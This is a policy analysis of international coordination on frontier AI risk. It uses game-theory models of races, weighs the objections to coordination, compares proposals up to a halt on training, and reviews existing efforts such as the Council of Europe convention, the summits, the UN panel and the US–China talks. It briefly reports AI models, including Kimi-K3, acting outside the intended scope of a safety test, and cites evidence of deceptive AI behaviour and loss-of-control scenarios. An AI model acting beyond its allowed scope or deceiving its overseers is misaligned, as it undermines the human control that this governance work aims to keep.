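|---|---|---|
| Unfair hiring or credit tools | Mostly | The victims and the organisation using the tool are in the region |
| A chatbot that mishandles users' data | Mostly | The region can block the service or fine local users of it |
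| Cyberattacks | No, though it can improve its defences | The attacker and the model can be anywhere |
| Misuse of AI to make pathogens | No | An outbreak can start abroad and spread |
| Loss of control over a model | No | The developer may train and test the model abroad and never sell it in the region |
| A race between developers | No | If one side slows down, another can overtake it |

If a hiring tool in Tallinn unfairly rejects older applicants, Estonian authorities can fine the company that sells it or stop employers from using it, whatever other countries do. They may still lack information that only the American developer of the underlying model has, so some help from abroad would be useful.

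Pathogens are much harder for one region to control through its own rules. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. Someone could also release an AI-designed pathogen far from where they designed it, as Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An outbreak could therefore reach Europe even if every developer that sells there followed strict rules.

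Loss of control means that an AI system operates without anyone controlling it and with no clear way to regain control. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems weren't capable of this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The break-ins of summer 2026 did not amount to loss of control. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that acted outside the intended scope of a safety test. Stricter rules for American developers alone would therefore address only part of the problem.

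### How borders weaken national rules

A country that relaxes its AI rules gets the benefit of faster development but bears only part of any damage, so it has too little reason to be careful. Economists call the damage that falls on other countries an externality. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives such externalities as one of two reasons for international cooperation. The other is that AI development crosses borders, so each regulator sees only part of the process.

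Differences between national rules allow regulatory arbitrage, or moving an activity to a country with looser rules. A company that moves must still comply with the AI Act if it sells in Europe, but a group that wanted to retrain an open-weight model for cyberattacks could rent chips wherever cloud companies check their customers least. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns of such moves and considers a harmonised international approach essential if governments want cloud companies to help with oversight.

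Governments also differ in their ability to manage AI risks. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government in a country with few users and no evaluators of its own can't easily test a foreign model. It may have to trust the developer or another government, and its networks may be easier to break into.

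Incompatible standards, such as a different report template in each country, are a milder problem. Every country would gain from a common format, though each might prefer its own. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which uses game theory to test AI models, treats standard-setting as this kind of coordination problem and capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by not cooperating.

The safety report that Bengio chairs makes no policy recommendations and describes the question of where coordination is needed as open. Two simple game-theory models make this question more precise.

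### A game that calls for incentives

Suppose two regions can each adopt strict or lax rules. Strict rules make developers screen requests for help with cyberattacks, and a region that adopts them loses 3 units as a result. Because attacks cross borders, one region's strict rules prevent 2 units of harm in each region. The table shows each region's gain or loss compared with both being lax, with Region 1's result first.

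| | Region 2 is strict | Region 2 is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Region 1 is strict | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| Region 1 is lax | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Strict rules in one region prevent 2 units of harm in each region and place a burden of 3 on the region that adopts them. If both regions are strict, each gains 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only Region 1 is strict, it loses 1, while Region 2 gains 2 without bearing any burden.

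If Region 2 is strict, Region 1 gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being strict. If Region 2 is lax, Region 1 gets 0 by being lax and −1 by being strict. Region 1 is therefore better off by 1 if it is lax, whatever Region 2 does. The same is true for Region 2, so in this prisoner's dilemma both regions are lax and get 0, although both would get 1 if both were strict.

Trust doesn't help here, because a region that was certain of the other's good faith would still do better by being lax. A penalty of more than 1 for lax rules would help by changing the payoffs. If a lax region lost trade worth 1.5, for example, being strict would be its best choice whatever the other did. A payment can also work. If Region 1 stays lax but pays 1.5 to Region 2 for being strict, each gains 0.5.

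In this example, Region 1 would adopt strict rules even without an agreement if they prevented damage of more than 3 at home. A large region such as the EU would suffer a larger share of the damage that its rules prevent than a small country would, so it has more reason to go first.

### A game that calls for assurance

In other cases the weakest rules determine the result. Suppose each region has a developer with a model that could help people make a pathogen. If either developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can download them, and the other region's strict rules give no protection. A region again loses 3 by adopting strict rules, but the rules prevent a loss of 5 in each region, and only if both regions adopt them.

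| | Region 2 is strict | Region 2 is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Region 1 is strict | +2, +2 | −3, 0 |
| Region 1 is lax | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

If Region 2 is strict, Region 1 does best by being strict too, since its payoff is then 2 rather than 0. If Region 2 is lax, strict rules would only cost Region 1 money. It is therefore stable for both regions to be strict or for both to be lax, because neither gains by changing its rules alone.

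Let p be the probability that Region 1 gives to Region 2's compliance. Strict rules have an expected value of 5p − 3, so Region 1 should adopt them when

5p − 3 > 0, or p > 0.6

At a probability of 50%, Region 1 expects to lose 0.5, and at 80% it expects to gain 1. Region 2 does the same calculation and knows that Region 1 does too. A rumour that one side has doubts can therefore be enough to make both relax their rules.

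In this game, neither region wants to cheat if the other complies. Each needs evidence that the other is complying, for example from inspections or shared test results, and penalties matter much less than in the first game.

As the danger grows, each region also needs less confidence that the other will comply. If strict rules spared each region 30 instead of 5, a 10% chance of compliance would be enough. Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost every task. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same, so even verification that is far from perfect could be enough.

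### Which game are the developers' governments playing?

The choice of game matters because people who think a race is inevitable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that the same race can be either game. Their model is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

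Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x, below one half, of arriving first. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

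The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival doesn't. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, that gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If c is 1, both countries accelerate and get 5 each, although each would have got 6 if both had kept to normal speed. If c is 2, neither country gains by accelerating as long as it expects the other to keep to normal speed.

In a version of the game with repeated rounds, countries can also revise their choices, and the threat of a future race can deter a country from accelerating now. This works only if each country can detect what the other is doing, and it works best when AGI seems far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

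Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a pause served each state's own interest. They assume that a state that races has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. For two equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all contest where the technology's path is fairly certain, their formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Above roughly 8.9 times, each state would pause even if its rival raced. Between those values, the states are in the assurance game, where each would pause only if its rival did.

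The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the chance of losing control is 5% instead of 15%, the first threshold rises from 1.6 to about 2.9. If the technology's path is less certain, that threshold falls to about 0.8. The 15% is a judgement, because Roussel and colleagues took it from surveys that asked researchers broader questions about bad outcomes. Two of the seven co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

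Companies may face a similar choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose products become dangerous when capabilities advance faster than safety. The firms race when the danger is low, restraint is the stable outcome when it is high, and either can happen in between. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The AI Act's weak control over unreleased models is therefore a problem for any agreement to slow down, as well as for European regulators.

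### What the models leave out

All these games assume that the players know the payoffs, but governments disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. A government that thinks one very unlikely will see a prisoner's dilemma where another sees a chance to cooperate. Better evidence about the danger could therefore help governments reach an agreement more than better diplomacy would.

Most of the games also give both sides the same costs and benefits, but a state that is behind may take risks that the leader wouldn't. Roussel and colleagues identify cases in which the leader pauses while the other side races to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency among players of a simplified race. Ignoring the risk of losing everything, two players who are always unsafe expect 68 points each, while two who are always safe expect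 59. Safety is better for both once that risk exceeds about 13%, but the unsafe choice still earns more points in every round.

States may also care more about their lead over rivals than about their absolute gains. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own capability minus a share of its rival's. By this measure, which doesn't count the risk of a distant accident, a state that pauses alone always loses security. Whether governments really think this way is an empirical question.

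Finally, many people and organizations influence a region's decisions. An election can replace a government that signed an agreement, and a company can lobby against it. With more than two players, one player outside the agreement may be enough to make cooperation fail in the second game.

### The case against coordination

Nobody yet knows which AI rules work, which is a good reason to let jurisdictions try different ones. If California makes developers publish their safety frameworks and the EU collects confidential documents, researchers can compare the results. A treaty would impose one approach, and its mistakes, everywhere. It would also be much harder to amend than the AI Act, which the EU changed within two years of adopting it, and voters can't remove an international body that makes a bad decision. Bengio and colleagues list the loss of sovereignty, experimentation and flexibility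 among the drawbacks of coordination.

The best reply is that coordination can be narrow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination has to address the gaps that cross-border development and use create, but doesn't require identical regulation everywhere. States could agree on minimum standards for pathogen risks and leave rules on hiring tools to each country. Letting countries experiment with different rules is also less valuable when one country's failure can harm all the others. And a region without its own frontier developer gives up less control by coordinating than it may seem, as Europeans learned when the US government cut off access to Fable 5.

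The second objection is that international negotiation is too slow. Models improve from month to month, while states with different priorities can negotiate for years and then produce a text vague enough for all of them to sign. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that there is currently no path to strong global governance and that the United States should build working rules at home first. Private governance organisations could then help, because they operate across borders more easily than governments do.

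A small group of states can move faster than a large one, and Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a few states and adding others later. In 2023 they proposed that states settle the structure of a new organisation within six months of a summit. More than three years later, states have not created one, which supports the sceptics. Still, governments can work on domestic rules and international talks at the same time, and a government that waits for a crisis before starting talks will have to negotiate in worse conditions.

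Critics also distrust the motives of companies that ask for restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower frontier development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. All four run companies near the frontier, so a cap on new models would protect their position. A €10 million safety test would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could bankrupt a start-up. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China, which would hold back some of his strongest competitors.

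This objection is strong against a general freeze but weaker against rules that apply only to the most capable models. In the cautious outcome that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader stops and waits for the firm behind it to catch up. Incumbents would lose part of their lead under rules along those lines, so their support for such rules would be a fair test of their motives.

Cheating may be the hardest problem. If two states agree to stop training larger models and one continues in secret, the honest state loses its lead and may not find out until its rival has a decisive advantage. Training also needs less computing power every year, so cheating gets easier to hide. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used this reasoning against the proposed ban on superintelligence, which it said would "hand an enormous advantage to China".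 Inspections strict enough to catch cheating may also expose military or commercial secrets.

Katzke and Futerman reply that a state that wins a reckless race may lose control of what it has built, so a rational government would cheat only if it expected its rival to cheat. They add that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites could see. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that a state that breaks an agreement improves its chance of winning but gives up the reduction in risk that the agreement brought.

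Both replies work only if the potential cheat believes in the danger, because a government that dismisses loss of control as a fantasy has strong reason to continue in secret. But the fear of cheating can also become an excuse for avoiding limits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes that every major player claims to support responsible AI, while arms-race rhetoric leads governments to postpone or weaken concrete limits, both at home and abroad.

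The last objection is that an international body that decides who may train advanced AI would hold enormous power. Its strongest members could capture it, or an authoritarian government could use the body's inspections to justify surveillance. A dissatisfied developer or citizen would have nowhere else to go, since the same rules would apply everywhere.

Defenders of international coordination answer that an AI race also concentrates power. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence that could defeat foreign armies could also dominate people at home, and that a country in a race would build it quickly, in secret and without public input. An international body's powers can also be limited. Trager and colleagues propose one that would certify countries' rules and leave companies to national regulators. This would make it much less threatening, but also less able to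 stop a government that breaks its promises.

### From shared science to a binding halt

Proposals range from exchanging information to stopping most frontier development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out a worldwide halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) offer an alternative that needs no agreement. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should become more resilient and keep its options open, whether or not anyone slows down.

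| Proposal | Who supports it | What states would have to accept | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience at home | Frelinger and Mueller | Spending on their own defences | Does nothing to slow a race |
| Domestic rules first, then private bodies that work across borders | *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* | No international duties for now | Leaves cross-border harm to others' goodwill |
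| Shared tests, standards and incident reports | *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Giving others information | Works only if the relevant actors take part |
| Certification of countries' AI rules | Trager and colleagues | Minimum standards, with trade limits for countries that fall short | Needs several large markets |
| Slower frontier development worldwide | Amodei | Limits on speed, and cooperation between the United States and China | Hidden progress is hard to detect |
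| A verified ban on superintelligence projects | Katzke and Futerman | Monitoring of the largest data centres | Depends on a shared belief in the danger |
| A halt to larger training runs and related research | Scher and colleagues | Training caps, chip monitoring and research bans | High cost, and great power for those who run it |

Certification with trade limits seems to suit the first game, because it penalises lax rules. Shared tests and incident reports suit the second game, where states mainly need confidence in each other, but they would do little against a state that profits from being lax.

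Scher and colleagues go furthest because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

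The agreement would therefore forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold for the AI Act's strict tier. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach the upper limit, so an unmonitored group could do little damage unless training became far more efficient. To prevent such efficiency gains, the agreement would also ban some research into better training methods.

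The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean forgoing useful AI, impose costs on industry, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They think a race would carry a greater risk of authoritarian rule, but this compares two hypothetical futures. They also accept that the political will for a halt doesn't yet exist.

The halt could make Europe's dependence on American and Chinese suppliers permanent, because existing models would stay in use but no European developer could train a new one to match them. The agreement's governing council would also begin with only two members, the United States and China. The EU has more influence over a certification scheme, because it could start one with other large markets and offer access to its customers in return.

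## What do existing multilateral efforts do, and whom do they bind?

None of the main international efforts on AI lets anyone inspect or fine a frontier developer. The Council of Europe's convention is the first treaty written for AI, but no country had ratified it as of March 2026. The other efforts are recommendations, voluntary codes, joint research and talks. Several have still changed what governments and companies do, mostly by giving them a shared definition, common evidence or a deadline.

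| Effort | Members | Legal force | Frontier models | Power to inspect or punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signed by 18 countries and the EU | Binds states that ratify it, once in force | No special rules | None over companies; states report on themselves |
| OECD principles (2019) | 38 OECD members and eight other countries | Political commitment | Treated like other AI | None |
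| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | 193 countries | Voluntary | Treated like other AI | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Companies that choose to take part | Voluntary | Its main subject | None; companies report on themselves |
| Network of AI institutes (2024) | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Voluntary cooperation | Develops tests for them | None |
| AI summits (since 2023) | Different countries each time | Declarations and company pledges | The main subject at first, less so later | None |
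| UN scientific panel (2025) | 40 experts | Advice | One subject among several | None |
| UN dialogue (2026) | Open to all UN members | Discussion | Part of one theme in four | None |
| US–China dialogue (2026) | Two governments | Political understanding | Risks, benefits and incidents | None |
| China's world AI organisation | Proposed for all countries | A proposal | Not settled | None |

An EU regulation applies to companies directly, so the AI Office can write to a developer in San Francisco and cite an article of the AI Act. Most international texts address governments, which decide what, if anything, to ask of the companies on their territory. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) analyses 13 documents on AI from the EU and other international bodies, and only the AI Act is a regulation.

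### A treaty that leaves companies to governments

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened its AI convention for signature by countries in and outside Europe. The signatories include the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Ukraine, Canada, Japan and Uruguay. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden.

Signing the convention only announces that a country intends to join. The convention takes effect a little over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU would count towards the five but not towards the three. If the fifth signatory ratified on 10 January, for example, the convention would apply from 1 May. Golpayegani and colleagues write that none of the signatories had ratified it by March 2026, so it did not yet bind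 anyone.

A country that ratifies the convention must ensure that its public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, it can either apply the convention's duties or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. If the United States ratified the convention, Anthropic would therefore get no new duties unless the US government created some.

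The convention also has exceptions for security and research. Countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover national defence at all. An intelligence agency could use a frontier model to look for flaws in foreign software without being covered, while a tax office that used the same model to select people for audits would be covered.

The convention's exception for research and development is, as written, narrower than the AI Act's. It doesn't apply when testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which a model breaks into another organisation's systems and reads personal data might meet that condition, so a country that had ratified the convention would have some reason to regulate such tests. But nobody could fine the country for failing to do so. The convention relies on periodic reports and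 meetings of the countries that have joined.

The convention would change little in the EU, which plans to implement it through the AI Act and other existing law. It could matter more in the United Kingdom, which has no general AI law, but the government there could still comply by doing little, because the convention leaves it free to choose "appropriate measures".

### Principles and a questionnaire

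The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental text on AI in 2019 and revised it in 2023 and 2024. Under its principles, AI should be fair, transparent, secure and accountable. The latest version adds that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Countries that support the principles promise to do their best to follow them. The G20 based its own AI principles on the OECD's.

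The OECD's clearest practical effect comes from its definition of an AI system. The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use very similar definitions. This doesn't make any system safer, but a company that sells software in several countries is less likely to find that the same product counts as AI in one and not in another.

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI has much wider support, from 193 countries. It is addressed to governments, which apply it voluntarily, but it also offers ethical guidance to companies. Agreement on this scale was easier because no government had to change a law or give up a power to join.

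In the Hiroshima code, published in October 2023, the G7 governments ask companies that develop the most advanced models to take eleven steps, such as testing models before release, publishing their abilities and limits, and protecting their weights. The code sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

The OECD has run a reporting scheme for the code since February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire on matters such as how they identify risks, manage incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. The first 20 reports appeared in April 2025. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic took part, as did Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NEC, but no major Chinese developer did.

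The reports contain much more about procedures than about results. For example, a company can report that outside experts try to make its models misbehave without saying how often they succeed. The OECD analysed the first reports and found that large technology companies generally described more advanced testing than smaller firms, and that few companies outside the largest used technical markers to identify AI-generated content. Because companies volunteer to report, the sample probably makes the industry look more careful than it is.

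A hospital in Lyon could use such a report to find out whether its supplier's supplier has a process for handling incidents, but not whether the process works, because nobody checks the answers against the company's records. For the frontier developers that report, the scheme has mainly gathered information from blog posts and policy documents into a common format. The AI Act and California's law require more of the same companies.

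### What the institutes have tested together

Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. In November 2024, institutes and similar offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched a network to share research and develop common tests. They left out China, an omission that *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls unfortunate. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

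The network's first joint exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. It covered the model's academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when it was supposed to rely on a given text. The testers mainly learned that small differences in method could change a model's score, so two institutes that ran what they thought was the same test might get different results.

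In the second exercise, Singapore coordinated tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether the models would help with violent or non-violent crime, privacy violations or copyright infringement, and whether their safeguards could resist attempts to bypass them. Both people and an AI model marked the answers. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm, and the AI marker's reliability also varied by language.

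This is useful for any country whose language developers neglect, but the numbers are small once they are divided up. With 6,000 prompts spread evenly over ten languages and five kinds of harm, each combination gets 120. If a model behaves safely 90% of the time, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 120) ≈ 0.054

or more than five percentage points either way. The exercise could therefore reveal a large weakness in Telugu, say, but not a small one.

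A third exercise in 2025 tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or email account. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another covered cyberattacks. The organisers again wanted to improve testing methods more than to compare models. This makes sense because an agent can fail a task for reasons unrelated to its abilities, such as a broken tool or too few attempts.

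The exercises give regulators better methods, but the network can't require a developer to provide a model or delay a release. Institutes have had more direct access through their own agreements with companies. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, though the companies could have refused. The AI Office doesn't depend on such agreements for models on the EU market.

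### What the summits produced

The United Kingdom held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also supported a scientific report, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Governments and researchers have used its findings widely, including on questions where countries disagree on policy.

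The Seoul summit in May 2024 had the clearest effect on companies. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks defining what level of risk would be intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before it opened.

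That timing is hard to explain without the summit. But the companies chose their own thresholds, and no one outside them could enforce their promise to stop.

The Paris summit put more emphasis on investment, jobs and access to AI. About 60 countries signed its closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States, the United Kingdom and China joined more than 80 other signatories in a declaration that listed voluntary initiatives and set no concrete limits on frontier models. Support for the summits' statements recovered as their demands on the most advanced developers weakened, though the change of government in Washington also affected what countries could agree on.

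### The UN's panel and the Geneva dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a yearly dialogue where governments discuss it. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, come from every region, and serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair it.

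The panel's mandate is to assess science, not prescribe policy, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The American government still objected, and when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, including the science of AI, the economy, security, human rights and AI governance. According to a United Nations press release (2026), the panel warns that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing abilities. It also says that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late.

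Bengio went further in his own statement, pointing to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and saying that science can't currently guarantee that more capable systems won't cause catastrophic harm, on their own or through malicious users. Much of the report, however, is about inequality between countries. It finds that AI's benefits are likely to go to countries that already have strong institutions, skills, data and infrastructure, while others may come to depend on systems designed without them in mind.

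The panel's advantage over the *International AI Safety Report* is its standing with governments that had little say in the Bletchley process. Its scientific contribution is harder to separate from the older report's, especially as Bengio chairs both. The panel's full report is due before the second dialogue in May 2027. It will show more clearly whether the panel adds new evidence or mainly brings existing evidence to more governments.

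Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its four themes were the opportunities and implications of AI, the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The United Nations (2026) received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers.

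According to IISD, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the meeting four priorities: safety, red lines (uses or abilities of AI that governments would agree to rule out), capacity and transparency. Red lines are not among the recurring themes that CADE lists from the co-chairs' summary, which are the gaps between countries, investment in computing power and skills, the protection of children and human rights, and international cooperation.

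The summary records what participants discussed and where they seemed to agree. Such a document can't ban an AI capability, require a developer to report an incident or give anyone the right to inspect a data centre. The Geneva meeting settled none of these issues, nor did it settle who would pay for the computing power that poorer countries asked for.

Unlike the G7 and the institutes' network, the dialogue gives countries with few AI researchers a chance to make requests of AI exporters. Few other forums offer this to governments that import all their AI. Kenya was the only African country in the network at its launch, and most African governments have no seat in any of the smaller groups. However, a meeting of 163 delegations is poorly suited to writing a testing standard.

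### Did Washington and Beijing sign an AI pact?

After Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, official statements showed only an agreement to hold talks on AI, though some reports described a signed pact. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, mentioned no document when he said that the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

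The American side said even less at first. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, written the week after the summit, notes that Washington had issued no statement like China's. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, did say that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminal groups. They had yet to do so, but his remark may be where the idea of a pact came from.

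China and the United States began talks on AI in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington later on, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

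The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese government called them an AI dialogue and said it would take place in November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't mean that the talks are limited to systems far more capable than people. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement used only "AI".

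Even this was a change of tone. Earlier in September, Dario Amodei had called for slower frontier development. Trump then dismissed fears about AI as a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States.

### Which incidents would justify a call?

Commentators have compared the planned channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline had a fairly clear purpose because both sides knew what a missile launch was. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which AI incidents would be serious enough to report through the new channel or what a warning would contain.

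Suppose a model under test in California broke into a hospital network in Shanghai. The developer would first have to notice the break-in and tell the American government, which would then have to decide whether the incident qualified for a warning to China and how much to reveal about the model. A warning within hours could stop Chinese officials from mistaking the break-in for an attack by the American state, but a warning two months later would be of little use.

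Few countries have the domestic system that such a channel needs. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by two Chinese researchers and one from Cambridge, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. At most seven of them (fewer than 30%) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses. The assessment covers published rules and institutions, so it may miss governments that share information privately.

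In November, Bessent said the two countries were setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This suggests the channel wasn't yet working six weeks after the governments announced it. He told an American audience that the dialogue should protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings.

Europe does not benefit directly from the channel between the United States and China. If an American model caused an incident in both Shanghai and Lyon, the US government could use the channel to contact the Chinese government, while the EU's AI Office would depend on the developer's report under the AI Act.

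### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Presidents Xi and Trump held their third meeting of 2026 in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention the round of AI talks planned for that month.

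Trump spoke about AI to the whole summit the same day. He called it almost completely good, with some bad elements that need careful management, and said the United States would not let anyone stifle it. Reports of one sentence differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on notes by White House reporters, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu's Turkish-language report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), says he opposed "globalist" regulation.

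The first version would reject strict rules anywhere, including in the United States, while the second would reject only rules made internationally. The second fits better with his government's actions. It restricted Anthropic's models in June and agreed to talks with China in September, but has opposed a role for the UN. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also reports Trump's remark as a rejection of global regulation.

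One report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), describes a bigger result. It says the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but not what the guardrails are. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese foreign ministry's account records Trump's call for cooperation on super intelligence but describes no specific mechanism. Without a text from either government, the reported agreement is best treated as a statement of intent.

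Chips remain the main obstacle. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips shortly before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the dispute as unresolved. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that the two sides could more easily show results and build trust through farm trade. The two sides expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

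### How much could the US–China talks achieve?

The American and Chinese governments have held talks on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation moved from AI risks to politics and trade. Later that year, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader made his statement conditional on the other's, and they signed no formal agreement.

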